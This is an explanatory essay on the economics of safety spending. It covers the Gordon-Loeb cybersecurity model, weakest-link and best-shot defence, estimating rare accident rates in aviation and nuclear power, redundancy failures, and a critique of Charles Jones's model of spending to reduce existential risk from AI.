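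The proof is short. Let p be the breach probability at the best level of spending, z*. At that point the next dollar reduces the remaining expected loss, Lp, by one dollar, which is a fraction 1/(Lp) of it. Every earlier dollar removed at least as large a fraction, so the original expected loss must satisfy

vL ≥ Lp × exp(z*/(Lp))

If u = z*/(Lp), then z*/(vL) is at most u × exp(−u), which has a maximum of 1/e at u = 1. A firm can therefore reach the ceiling only if it spends as much on security as it still expects to lose.

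### Shapes that break the bound

Gordon and Loeb left open whether the bound held for every function that meets their assumptions. Willemson, in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, showed that it does not. He used the function

S = v(1 − z/b)^k

where b is the sum that eliminates the risk entirely. Suppose that v = 0.5, L = $1 million, k = 3 and b = $667,000. The best spending is then $222,000, or 44 percent of the expected loss.

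Three successive payments of $222,000 would lower the breach probability from 50 percent to 14.8, then to 1.9, then to zero. Returns diminish, because the payments remove 35, 13 and 2 percentage points. But each payment removes a larger share of the remaining risk (70, 87.5 and 100 percent), so Lelarge's condition fails.

A function that reaches zero also breaks Gordon and Loeb's assumption that no finite sum buys perfect security. Willemson fixed this by keeping the curve unchanged until just past the optimum, then bending it so that it approaches zero without reaching it. This leaves the optimum in place and satisfies all the original assumptions. As k falls towards 2, optimal spending approaches 50 percent of the expected loss. If the second derivative of S is allowed to be discontinuous, k can fall towards 1 and the share approaches 100 percent. The curve is then almost a straight line,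 so a firm that finds the first dollar worthwhile may keep spending until it has removed nearly all the risk.

Kjell Hausken had already published counterexamples, but Willemson notes that they depart further from the model because they abandon diminishing returns. One is an S-shaped curve, on which early spending achieves little. Monitoring software might work this way if it is of little use until it covers most of a network. Say the breach probability is 50 percent with no spending, 48 percent at $100,000, 30 percent at $200,000, 8 percent at $300,000 and 5 percent at $400,000. With L at $1 million, the first $100,000 reduces the expected loss by only $20,000, and a manager who judged by that result would stop too soon. The third $100,000 reduces it by $220,000, and $300,000 is the best of these amounts, at 60 percent of the $500,000 loss expected with no spending.

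A threshold is the extreme case. Suppose that replacing an old system cuts the breach probability from 50 to 5 percent, but replacing part of it achieves nothing. Full replacement reduces the expected loss by $450,000. If it costs $440,000, the firm should spend 88 percent of its expected loss, and if it costs $460,000, it should spend nothing. Fixed costs can also push the best level of spending above the bound. If the firm in the first example had to pay $100,000 before any of its other spending took effect, its total would be $224,000, or 45 percent of the expected loss, and the spending would still be worthwhile. Gordon and Loeb said that their bound "critically depends" on the absence of such costs.

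*Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016), a later guide to the model, accepts that the 37 percent rule can fail when Lelarge's condition is not met. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies the rule to safeguards for AI agents, such as review staff and circuit breakers, and concludes that their budget should not exceed a third of the expected harm. That conclusion needs evidence that these safeguards have the returns the rule assumes, but a review team may well need a minimum size before it catches much. Gordon and Loeb also excluded catastrophic losses, because decision makers would not judge them by the average outcome alone.

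The bound also depends on whose losses count. If the breach in the first example would harm customers as much as the firm, the loss to society, L, is $2 million, twice the firm's own. The best spending for society rises to $216,000, which is 43 percent of the firm's own expected loss and more than the firm has reason to spend.

### Several defenders

Customers, suppliers and other firms on a network take precautions as well, and the safety of each can depend on all of them. Jack Hirshleifer described three ways in which such contributions combine in 1983. Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, applied them to computer systems, with the walls of a city as his illustration:

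- **Total effort:** safety depends on the sum of the efforts, as when all the builders add to the strength of one wall.
- **Weakest link:** safety depends on the least effort, as when the enemy climbs over the lowest stretch.
- **Best shot:** safety depends on the greatest effort, as when the city has several walls and only the highest matters.

In computing, a group of volunteers searching the same program for bugs is close to a total-effort case. A network that one stolen password would open is a weakest-link case, and a software fix that one expert writes for everybody is a best-shot case.

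Suppose three defenders make efforts of 2, 5 and 8. The table shows how safety changes when one of them adds a unit of effort.

| Rule | Safety now | Extra unit from the defender at 2 | Extra unit from the defender at 5 | Extra unit from the defender at 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total effort | 15 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| Weakest link | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Best shot | 8 | 8 | 8 | 9 |

A researcher could not work out how safe the defenders were from their total effort of 15 units alone. Dividing the same 15 units equally would raise weakest-link safety from 2 to 5, and concentrating them in one defender would raise best-shot safety from 8 to 15.

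Varian assumes that all defenders weigh only their own benefits and costs. Suppose now that the three defenders would choose efforts of 2, 5 and 8 if the others did nothing. Under total effort, the defender who wants 8 supplies all of it and the other two free-ride, so safety is 8 instead of 15. The outcome is the same under best shot. Under the weakest-link rule, the defender with the least to gain relative to the cost of effort sets the level for everyone. Nobody gains by going above 2, so all three settle there, or lower if they expect less of one another. They are not free-riding, because any of them who did less would also be less safe.

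Free-riding leaves total effort too low, because the defender who does the work ignores the benefit to the others. It can also leave the work to a defender when someone else could do it at lower cost. When defenders' costs vary, adding defenders makes a total-effort system more reliable, because the group is more likely to include someone who can do the work at low cost. But it makes a weakest-link system less reliable. For instance, if each computer has a 2 percent chance of a serious configuration error, the chance of at least one is 18 percent in a network of 10 computers and 87 percent in a network of 100.

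Cheng (2005), in *Redundancy and Reliability*, shows that free-riding can make a system with more redundancy less reliable. For example, a checker working alone might catch 90 percent of errors. If adding a second checker leads each to relax and catch only 60 percent, together they miss 16 percent of errors instead of 10.

How efforts combine also affects which liability law works. Varian finds that under total effort, the defender with the lowest costs will make the right effort if the law makes that defender pay everyone else's losses. This fails under weakest link because the system needs effort from every defender, and those who receive full compensation have no reason to make any. A negligence standard, under which defenders pay only if they fall short of a required level of effort, can solve the problem.

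Harrison and Hirshleifer (1987), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*, tested all three rules in the laboratory. The subjects' behaviour strongly confirmed the theory when they chose in turn, but only partly when they chose simultaneously. Firms often cannot see each other's precautions, so the simultaneous version is probably more realistic for computer security.

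### Attackers who adapt

Gordon and Loeb acknowledged that they had not considered how attackers change their strategies when a firm spends more. An attacker may respond to better defences by trying harder, which cancels some of the benefit, much as drivers' offsetting behaviour does. Or the attacker may give up, which adds to the benefit.

In Varian's model of an attacker and a defender, the probability of failure depends on the difference between their efforts. Suppose a unit of effort costs each of them $1, and a failure would cost the defender $1,000 and gain the attacker $400. The attacker gives up, and the defender makes just enough effort to deter an attack. If the attacker could gain $2,000, the defender would have to work at full capacity and the attacker would keep attacking. A rise in the value of stolen data can therefore make a firm much less safe, even if its defences and their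 price stay the same.

In *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026), the defender can pay to discover flaws sooner or repair them faster, and the attacker responds. If existing defences do not deter attacks, the defender's best policy is to buy enough to deter them, provided the price of either discovery or repair is below a limit. Each limit rises in proportion to the potential loss. If both prices are above their limits, the defender does better to invest less, or nothing, and accept continued attacks.

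Adaptive attackers can also raise the best level of spending well above Gordon and Loeb's bound. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) concludes that a defender may reasonably spend as much as L, the whole potential loss, whereas in Gordon and Loeb's model a firm always spends less than vL. That model treats v as fixed, but an attacker who works harder can raise the chance of a breach above v, so a firm that does little can have an expected loss greater than vL.

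*The Adversarial Discount* (2026) likewise finds that attackers make defences less effective and so raise the best level of spending. Lower effectiveness alone does not always have this effect. In the ratio formula, with v, L and β as before, halving α from 0.00002 to 0.00001 raises the best level of spending from $108,000 to $124,000. Halving α again lowers it to $116,000, because security has become poor value. The breach probability rises from 16 to 22 to 32 percent.

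### What breach data can show

To estimate S, a researcher would need breach rates for firms that spend different amounts but have the same initial vulnerability and face the same attackers. The available figures are much cruder. Gordon and Loeb cite a survey by the Computer Security Institute and the FBI in which 91 percent of respondents had detected a breach in the previous twelve months. Among organisations that estimated their losses, the average was over $2 million. But the survey misses undetected breaches, and a firm that buys better monitoring will detect more of them. Its spending may appear to cause breaches, just as attentive nurses appeared to cause bedsores. Reverse causation is also likely, because the firms that attract the most attacks have the most reason to spend.

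Differences between attackers are also hard to account for. In a separate paper on contests between firms and hackers, Hausken (2006) points out that many attackers are unknown. Breach rates from one year may be a poor guide to the next if attackers have changed their methods.

Gordon and Loeb derived their model "without using any data", according to *Gordon-Loeb Models*, lecture slides from the CSU Cybersecurity Center. The Robert H. Smith School of Business (2007), at Gordon and Loeb's own university, says later tests in several settings have "at least partially confirmed" the model. Gordon and Loeb themselves proposed testing whether organisations invest as the model recommends. Such a test shows how managers behave, but managers could follow the recommendations even if S had a quite different shape.

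*Investing in Cybersecurity* says there is no absolute procedure for determining how productive security spending is. It illustrates the model with an imaginary company whose data sets include two worth $100 million each. One has a vulnerability of 20 percent and the other 80 percent, so the expected losses are $20 million and $80 million. Yet the company should spend $4 million on the safer set and only $3 million on the more vulnerable one. The example assumes that spending z million dollars reduces a vulnerability of v to v/(1 + z) for the safer set and v/(1 + z)³ for the other, so the first few million remove nearly all the risk to the more vulnerable data.

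*Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) recommends that analysts state where their functions come from and test how much the answer depends on them. Varying α alone is not enough, because switching from the ratio formula to the power formula changes the best spending from $200,000 to zero for information with a 90 percent vulnerability.

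## Airlines and nuclear plants: accidents too rare to count

Computer breaches happen often enough for researchers to count, but a nuclear plant can run for its whole life without a meltdown even if its safety spending is useless. In *Simplifying the Regulation of Small Nuclear Reactors*, the economist Matthew Kahn writes of a "latent production function" of nuclear disaster. More effort presumably lowers the risk, but there have been too few accidents to show by how much.

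### Inference from a clean record

Suppose that every flight has the same probability p of an accident, independently of the others. The chance of n flights without an accident is then (1 − p)^n. The 95 percent upper bound on p is the value at which a clean record would have only a 5 percent chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

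p ≈ 3/n

Under the statisticians' rule of three, an airline with 1,000 accident-free flights can rule out, with 95% confidence, accident rates above 3 in 1,000. The large American airlines that *Profitability and Product Quality* (Rose, 1990) studied had about 3 accidents per million departures in the early 1980s. A new airline would need a million flights without an accident to show that it was no worse.

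Official targets are stricter. Lecture slides by risk specialist Didier Sornette give the international target for reactor core damage as once in 10,000 reactor-years, and for a large radioactive release as about a tenth of that rate. For airliners, *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites a limit of one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of operation. The rule of three converts each target into the operating experience needed to support it.

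| Target | Accident-free experience needed | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 accidents per million flights | 1 million flights | 14 years for an airline with 200 flights a day |
| 1 core-damage accident per 10,000 reactor-years | 30,000 reactor-years | 67 years for 450 reactors |
| 1 large release per 100,000 reactor-years | 300,000 reactor-years | 670 years for 450 reactors |
| 1 catastrophic failure per billion hours | 3 billion hours | 900 years for 1,000 aircraft flying 3,300 hours a year each |

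A fleet of 450 reactors that exactly met the core-damage target would have an accident every 22 years on average, and only a 5 percent chance of going 67 years without one. Even a fleet ten times safer than the target would have about a one-in-four chance of failing this test. The world's reactors have already had accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, and a single accident raises the 95 percent upper bound on the accident rate from 3/n to about 4.7/n, where n is the number of reactor-years observed.

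Estimating a marginal product is harder still, because it requires comparing two small risks. If half of the 450 reactors adopted a measure that cut each reactor's risk of core damage from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 20,000 a year, a researcher would need about 2,000 years of data to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. Over that time, there would be about 45 accidents at the reactors without the measure and 23 at those with it.

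### Software that must almost never fail

Software failures can also be too rare to count, even when engineers test a program before anyone's life depends on it. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a program with a 1 in a billion chance of failing on a 10-hour flight. Its average time to failure is 10 billion hours. Testers running ten copies at once would wait an average of about 114,000 years to see one failure.

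Testers normally repair a program each time it fails, so they might hope to predict its reliability from the rate of improvement. In one experiment that Butler and Finelli used, a program failed on 98 percent of inputs after the first repair and on 0.08 percent after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the target for a 10-hour flight after 23 repairs, but finding the last of those bugs would take 340,000 years.

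Littlewood and Strigini describe the slowdown as a law of diminishing returns. During tests of a command and control system, the estimated time between failures rose by a factor of 3.6 while total testing time rose by a factor of almost 12, an elasticity of about 0.5. Testers tend to find the faults that cause the most failures first, so the remaining faults matter less and less. In some large systems, a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

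They also worked out what an observer with no prior knowledge should believe after t₀ hours without a failure. The chance that the program survives another t hours is

t₀/(t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours of testing without a failure, there is an even chance of another 1,000 without one and a 1 in 1,000 chance of another million. A stronger claim needs evidence from outside the test, such as the developers' past success. But even if all ten of their earlier projects met the same target, a similar calculation gives the next one only an 11 in 12 chance of meeting it.

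Faster computers have since made much longer simulated tests possible. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, stress that they never proposed a fixed numerical limit on what testing can establish. Longer tests still leave other doubts, such as whether the program that checks the answers is correct. Littlewood and Strigini mention a proposed British reactor whose protection system must fail no more than once in a billion demands. By the rule of three, demonstrating this would take 3 billion simulated emergencies without a failure. If there is a 1 percent chance that the checking program cannot recognise a failure, more tests with it will not remove that doubt.

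### Airline profits and airline accidents

Economists who cannot wait for disasters count something more frequent, such as minor accidents, near misses or emergency shutdowns. The difficulty is that

disaster rate = incident rate × chance that an incident becomes a disaster

and a safety measure can change either factor without the other. Take a plant with 100 incidents a year, of which 90 are false alarms and 10 are real faults that could become disasters. Better sensors that eliminate the false alarms cut the count by 90 percent and leave the danger as it was. Better emergency cooling might halve the danger and leave the count at 100.

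Rose used both accidents and incidents. She had no adequate figures for what airlines spent on maintenance, training or newer aircraft, so she examined whether profits predicted safety, since an airline short of money may cut such spending. Her data covered 35 large American airlines between 1957 and 1986. Fatal accidents averaged only 0.165 per airline per year, so she counted every accident that involved a death, a serious injury or substantial damage to the aircraft, which raised the average to 1.35. Her model, in outline, was

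expected accidents = departures × exp(b₀ + b₁ × last year's profit margin + other factors)

The other factors included flight length, the airline's experience, the share of international flights and the year. Using the previous year's margin avoids one form of reverse causation, in which an accident lowers the same year's profits.

Rose's main estimate of b₁ was −0.97, with a standard error of 0.54, so the 95 percent confidence interval just includes zero. At that estimate, an airline whose margin was 7.6 percentage points higher would have 7.4 percent fewer accidents, or 3.17 per million departures instead of 3.42. The effect was larger and clearer when she compared each airline with itself in other years, which counts against the explanation that some airlines had better managers throughout. It seemed strongest among the smaller airlines, though the accident data were too sparse to confirm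 this.

Incidents were far more common than accidents, at 87 per million departures in 1981–86. Among smaller airlines, a profit margin one percentage point higher was associated with 4 to 8 percent fewer reported incidents, while among the largest airlines, higher profits were associated with slightly more.

There is reason to distrust these incident counts. International flights had about 35 percent more accidents than domestic flights, other things equal, but only 1 to 5 percent as many reported incidents. Rose thought airlines probably failed to report many incidents abroad, where the regulator had less information. Careful airlines may also report more of their incidents than careless ones, which could explain the odd result for the largest companies. Among small airlines, she expected those in financial trouble to report a smaller share of their incidents, which would make the pattern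 she found harder to detect. Her result for small airlines is therefore more credible than the quality of the data suggests.

The relation between profit and safety may be more complicated than a straight line. A later study of 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007 found that airlines were safest when their finances were either much better or much worse than in the recent past, according to BYU, the university behind the study. Neither airline study measured safety spending, so, like Ichniowski's study of paper mills, neither gives the marginal product of that spending.

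### Nuclear plants under new owners

From the late 1990s, American utilities sold almost half of the country's 103 reactors to companies that sold power at market prices (Davis and Wolfram, *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency*). Some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety to save money. Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared the change in safety at the sold plants with the change over the same period at plants that utilities kept. Like the study of Californian hospitals, this "difference-in-differences" study assumes that safety would have followed the same trend in both groups without the sales.

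Hausman had no meltdowns to count, so she used proxies, including fires, serious enforcement actions by the regulator, workers' exposure to radiation, and "initiating events", which are unplanned changes in power that indicate a malfunction. She reports that, if anything, these measures improved at the sold plants, although unsafe events were so rare that the estimates were noisy. The improvement is more impressive because the plants were also running more, which gave accidents more opportunity to occur. Davis and Wolfram estimate that generation rose by 10 percentage points, or more than 40 billion kilowatt-hours a year.

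This finding is weak support for the claim that the sales made plants safer, because it depends on two years of data. Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, re-examined the initiating events after correcting what they considered problems with the data and methods. They found that a sale had a much smaller effect, which was no longer statistically significant when they left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman (2019) responded to their points in *Comment*, but neither side found that safety had collapsed.

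Hausman's explanation for the improvement also shows a weakness in the proxies. An owner who sells power at market prices loses a lot of money when a reactor shuts down, so has a strong incentive to prevent the events that cause shutdowns. The incentive to prevent a catastrophe is weaker because the law limits the owner's liability. An owner could therefore prevent small, costly interruptions while neglecting a remote danger, and the counts would improve without any fall in the risk of disaster. Hausman assumes that her measures rise and fall with that risk, which she says nobody can measure directly. She adds that the result may depend on a strict regulator with the power to close unsafe plants.

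Counts of nuclear events also depend heavily on the threshold for including them. French operators report about 12,000 events a year and class 600 to 800 of them as significant for safety, according to *Reassessing the safety of nuclear power*. A modest change in how they classify events could look like a large change in safety.

### Backups that fail together

Since nobody can observe very small risks directly, engineers often calculate them from the failure rates of parts. If two devices each fail 1 time in 100, and either is enough to prevent an accident, both fail together 1 time in 10,000. This assumes that the failures are independent. Suppose instead that 5 percent of each device's failures have a common cause, such as a flood or a maintenance error, that disables both. The chance of losing both is then

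0.05 × 0.01 + (0.95 × 0.01)² ≈ 0.0006

or about 6 in 10,000. A third identical device would lower this only to 5 in 10,000, although independent failures would imply 1 in a million. Halving the share of common-cause failures would do more than the third device, bringing the risk with two devices down to about 3.5 in 10,000. The same number of backups can therefore have very different value, depending on whether they share a power supply, a room or a repair crew.

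To make software more reliable, engineers can ask separate teams to write the same program and let the versions vote on each answer. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 versions on a million inputs and found far more simultaneous errors than independence would allow. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so separately written versions can still fail on the same ones. Suppose that 1 percent of inputs are hard, each version independently fails on a tenth of these, and no version fails on the rest. Each version then fails once in 1,000 inputs, but a given pair fails together once in 10,000, compared with once in a million if failures were independent across all inputs.

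Extra equipment can also add dangers. Institutional Investor's *Fail-Safe Operations Failing to Be Safe* recounts the example of an aircraft with extra engines, which is less likely to lose them all but more likely to have one explode. This table uses invented numbers. It assumes that each engine has a 1 in 100,000 chance of stopping on a flight and a 1 in 100 million chance of exploding and destroying the aircraft, and that the aircraft can fly on any one engine.

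| Engines | Crashes because all engines stop, per 100 million flights | Crashes because an engine explodes, per 100 million flights | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1 | 1,001 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 2 | 2.01 |
| 3 | almost 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | almost 0 | 4 | 4 |

The second engine prevents 999 crashes. The third causes about one, so its marginal product is negative.

### More guards, less security

The engine example comes from the political scientist Scott Sagan. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, experts urged Congress to put more guards at American nuclear facilities. Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, warned that this could backfire. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, lists his three reasons. The first is common-mode error, in which a new guard may be working for terrorists and defeat the whole force from within. The second is social shirking, in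 which guards may pay less attention because they expect their colleagues to be watching. The third is overcompensation, in which managers who feel better protected may take more risks.

If 1 guard in 1,000 is a potential traitor, a force of 10 has about a 1 percent chance of including at least one, and a force of 100 has about a 10 percent chance. If any traitor can let the attackers in, hiring more guards makes the insider problem worse.

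Bunn, in *Thinking About How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replied that a larger force lets managers require two guards wherever one could cause a catastrophe, as the military does when handling nuclear weapons. A traitor then needs an accomplice. A force of 100 has only about a 0.5 percent chance of including two or more traitors, compared with a 1 percent chance that a force of 10 includes one. The extra 90 guards can therefore help or harm, depending on the rules they work under.

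Ghaffarzadegan's computer simulation supported two of Sagan's three hypotheses, but a simulation only shows what follows from its assumptions. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* cites a database in which guards committed 41 percent of insider thefts at guarded non-nuclear facilities. This confirms that guards can be a threat, but nobody can tell whether a facility had too many without knowing how many employees were guards and how many thefts they prevented. Sagan said in CISAC's *Insider Threats* (2017) that the exchange with Bunn had made them realise how little good empirical work existed.

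### Complexity and the record of aviation

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued more broadly that some accidents are inevitable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. Complexity lets small failures combine in ways nobody foresaw, and tight coupling means that one failure leads to the next before anyone can intervene. Safety devices can make matters worse because they add parts, which increases the number of possible interactions. Ten parts can interact in 45 pairs, and twenty parts in 190. One of his cases was the Fermi reactor near Detroit, where in 1966 a metal plate that designers had added as a safety measure came loose, blocked coolant and caused a partial meltdown.

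Commercial aviation is evidence against the view that complexity keeps accident rates high. Airlines replaced propeller planes with jets and added more automation, yet Rose's model shows the accident rate falling by about 7 percent a year, a total fall of 87 percent from 1957 to 1986. The Cato Institute's *Making Sense of the Airline Safety Debate* reports that fatal accidents fell from an average of 6.3 a year before economic deregulation to 3.8 a year after it, even without adjusting for growth in traffic. Todd La Porte and other Berkeley researchers, who studied air traffic control, argued that organisations can run such complex systems very safely through training, backups and constant attention to error.

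This record refutes a strong version of Perrow's claim, in which more safety equipment makes a complex system no safer overall. It is consistent with his point that unforeseen combinations of failures will sometimes cause an accident, since a falling accident rate can still be above zero. Success in aviation does not necessarily carry over to nuclear power, because investigators there have far fewer accidents to learn from. The airlines in Rose's sample had roughly 33 accidents a year between them, most of them not fatal. A world fleet of 450 reactors that just met its core-damage target would take more than 700 years to have 33 core-damage accidents.

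## National spending against AI catastrophe: Charles Jones's model

Nuclear engineers can learn from a few past accidents, but no AI system has caused a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction, so there is no record from which to estimate how much spending would lower that risk. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) therefore assumed a relationship between spending and risk and calculated how much a country should spend if it were right. In most of the cases he tried, the answer was at least 1 percent of gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything the country produces in a year. One percent of U.S. GDP is about $290 billion.

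### The risk function and the spending rule

Jones's risk function is

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αNx)

Here δ(x) is the probability that AI wipes out humanity at the end of a period of T years. Each of N people gives up an amount x for safety, so total spending is Nx. With no spending, the risk is δ₀. Spending can remove a share φ of this risk, and the rest, (1 − φ)δ₀, remains however much is spent. The parameter α sets how quickly spending removes the removable part.

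α is hard to guess, so Jones derives it from ξ, which is easier to picture: the fraction of the removable risk that spending a year's GDP would eliminate. In his baseline, δ₀ is 1 percent, and φ and ξ are both one half. Spending a year's GDP then lowers the risk from 1 percent to 0.75 percent, and spending a second year's GDP lowers it to 0.625 percent. The curve has the same shape as the one for the invented factory whose managers bought guards and slowed the line.

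Jones then imagines a typical person who divides an income y between consumption c and safety spending x, and who cares only about their own life. This person maximises

u(c) + (1 − δ(x))βV

where u(c) is the satisfaction from consumption during the period, V is the value of life after it, and β discounts the future. The best x is the one at which giving up another dollar of consumption costs as much satisfaction as the better chance of survival brings. If s is the share of income that goes to safety, this condition becomes

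s/(1 − s) = elasticity of risk × risk × value of life

The elasticity here is positive when spending lowers the risk, and the value of life is in years of consumption. American agencies value a life at about $10 million, and the average American consumes about $56,000 a year, so a life is worth about 180 years of consumption. Jones takes 0.01 as a cautious elasticity and 1 percent as the risk:

0.01 × 0.01 × 180 = 0.018

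Jones's rough figure for spending is 1.8 percent of GDP. He offers the elasticity of 0.01 as plausible but doesn't derive it from any data. It sounds modest, since one percent more spending would lower a 1 percent risk only to 0.9999 percent, but Danial Lashkari put two question marks over it in *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*.

### Calibration and results

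For his main results, Jones chose a baseline value for each parameter and a range to reflect uncertainty about it.

| Parameter | Baseline | Range in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Risk with no spending, δ₀ | 1% | 0 to 2% |
| Share of risk that money can remove, φ | 0.5 | 0 to 1 |
| Fraction of removable risk that a year's GDP eliminates, ξ | 0.5 | 0 to 0.99 |
| Value of life | $10 million | $5 million to $15 million |
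| Years until the danger arrives, T | 10 | 5 to 20 |

He also assumed that the value of extra consumption falls fairly quickly as people get richer, and that people discount the future by 1 percent a year. Under his baseline assumptions, the optimal level of spending is 15.8 percent of GDP a year, or about $4.6 trillion for the United States. Jones then changed one assumption at a time.

| Case | Best spending, share of GDP per year | Remaining risk | Removable risk eliminated |
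|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% | 0.67% | 67% |
| Risk of 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% | 44% |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% | 80% |
| Money can remove 20% of the risk | 5.9% | 0.93% | 33% |
| Money can remove 80% of the risk | 20.8% | 0.39% | 76% |
| A year's GDP eliminates 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% | 15% |
| A year's GDP eliminates 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% | 0.57% | 87% |
| Life worth $5 million | 8.3% | 0.78% | 44% |
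| Life worth $15 million | 20.2% | 0.62% | 75% |
| Danger arrives in 5 years | 16.9% | 0.78% | 44% |
| Danger arrives in 20 years | 10.2% | 0.62% | 76% |
| Some value placed on future people | 29.5% | 0.56% | 87% |

Making spending more effective can raise or lower the best budget. When ξ rises from 0.2 to 0.5, the budget grows from 7.2 to 15.8 percent because spending on safety becomes more worthwhile. A further rise to 0.8 shrinks the budget to 12.5 percent because less money is needed. Gordon and Loeb's ratio formula behaves the same way.

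The elasticity at the best level of spending is 0.275 in the baseline and ranges from 0.058 to 0.701 in the other cases. The rough calculation used 0.01, so the detailed results depend on a much more optimistic assumption about how much spending reduces risk.

Jones also ran 10 million simulations, drawing each parameter at random from its range, and repeated the exercise with two changes.

| | Main simulations | Some value placed on future people | Risk anywhere from 0 to 10% |
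|---|---|---|---|
| Average best spending, share of GDP | 8.1% | 18.4% | 20.7% |
| Simulations in which the best spending is zero | 33.1% | 15.0% | 12.8% |
| Simulations in which it is at least 1% of GDP | 65.1% | 84.2% | 86.5% |

In the main simulations, optimal spending is almost always either zero or very large. It falls between zero and 1 percent of GDP in fewer than 2 percent of cases.

### When the best spending is zero

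Each dollar in Jones's function achieves less than the one before, so if the first dollar is not worth spending, no later dollar is. He shows that the benefit of the first dollar is approximately

ξ × T × WTP

where WTP, the willingness to pay, is what people would give to eliminate all the removable risk, as a share of one year's GDP. The value of life falls from 180 to about 120 years of consumption once Jones allows for discounting and for the ten years that people will already have lived. WTP at the baseline is therefore 0.5 × 0.01 × 120 = 0.6, and the first dollar brings a benefit of 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = $3. If φ or ξ were a fifth of its baseline value, the benefit would be 60 cents. If the risk were 0.1 percent, it would be 30 cents. In any of these cases the best spending is zero.

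This result depends on the exponential form. At x = 0, the marginal product of spending is αNφδ₀, a finite number that can be too small to justify the first dollar. The rough calculation used a constant elasticity, which makes the curve infinitely steep at zero, so some spending is always worthwhile, however small the risk.

A slightly different function gives a very different answer. Suppose that the exponent falls with the square root of spending, and that spending a year's GDP still eliminates half of the removable risk. With a risk of 0.1 percent and everything else at the baseline, the best level of spending is about 0.34 percent of GDP, or roughly $100 billion a year, whereas Jones's function gives zero. Both functions give the same risk reduction for a year's GDP, but they differ in how much the first few billion dollars achieve. The square-root curve would suit a field in which a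 few cheap precautions remove a good part of the danger. If the curve is S-shaped, as it may be for monitoring software, the effect of the first dollar is a poor predictor of the effect of later spending.

### Ten years of costs

Jones's results are hard to reconcile with the value he places on life. If a person's life is worth $10 million, eliminating a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to them. Spread over ten years, that is $10,000 a year, or about 12 percent of GDP per person. Yet in his baseline, people spend 15.8 percent of GDP a year for ten years to eliminate only a third of the risk.

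This seems to happen because the costs and benefits in the March 2025 version cover different lengths of time. Ten years of spending enter the risk function, because αN = −T × ln(1 − ξ). But the consumption people give up enters only once, and is weighed against a value of life measured in single years of consumption. If the lost consumption counts in every year, T cancels out and the benefit of the first dollar is roughly ξ × WTP. At the baseline this is 30 cents, so optimal spending is zero. The same correction reduces the rough figure of 1.8 percent to about 0.18 percent.

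If costs are counted in all ten years, the risk must be ten times as high for the model to give Jones's original answers. The best spending is then 8.3 percent of GDP if the risk is 5 percent and 15.8 percent if it is 10 percent. At a risk of 1 percent, the best spending is zero with the exponential curve and 0.34 percent of GDP with the square-root curve.

The simulations need the same correction. A government that does not know the true parameters can choose only one budget, so it should consider the average benefit of a dollar across all the possibilities, which is slightly different from what the simulations calculate. With Jones's ranges and the corrected costs, the average benefit of the first dollar is about 50 cents if the risk lies between 0 and 2 percent, and about $2.60 if it lies between 0 and 10 percent.

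### The argument premise by premise

Without the utility function, the argument for large spending multiplies four numbers. Take a life worth $10 million, a risk of 1 percent, a removable share of one half, and a year's GDP that eliminates half of that share. The benefit per person is

$10,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.5 = $25,000

and the cost is a year's GDP per person, about $85,000. If the risk is 5 percent, the benefit is $125,000 and the money is well spent. At a risk of 1 percent, the same reduction would be worth buying only if it cost less than $25,000 per person, so everything depends on how well anyone knows the four numbers.

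**The size of the risk.** Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of the existential risk from AI was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question. A risk that large over the next ten years would justify large spending even with the corrected costs, but the survey did not limit the danger to that period. Lashkari adds that people tend to misjudge small probabilities and that the wording of such questions can influence the answers. He quotes Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association of AI researchers, who complained that many of the questions were written from the viewpoint of people already worried about extinction. The researchers' answers are opinions about an unprecedented event, so nobody can check them against a record the way Rose could check accident rates.

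No evidence supports the baseline value of one half for φ, the share of the risk that money can remove. Jones considers two sources of danger: people who use AI to make something like a supervirus, and an AI system that turns on humanity. A country could spend heavily on the safety of its own systems and still be exposed to one built elsewhere, so φ may be much smaller for a single nation than for the world.

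Jones assumes a safety production function, meaning how effectively money reduces the risk. The Danish nursing study could divide deaths by nurses, but no comparable figures exist for AI catastrophe. Jones lets ξ vary between 0 and 0.99, which reflects uncertainty about its value but provides no evidence of what it is. His finding that spending at least 1 percent of GDP is optimal in 65 percent of simulations depends directly on that range.

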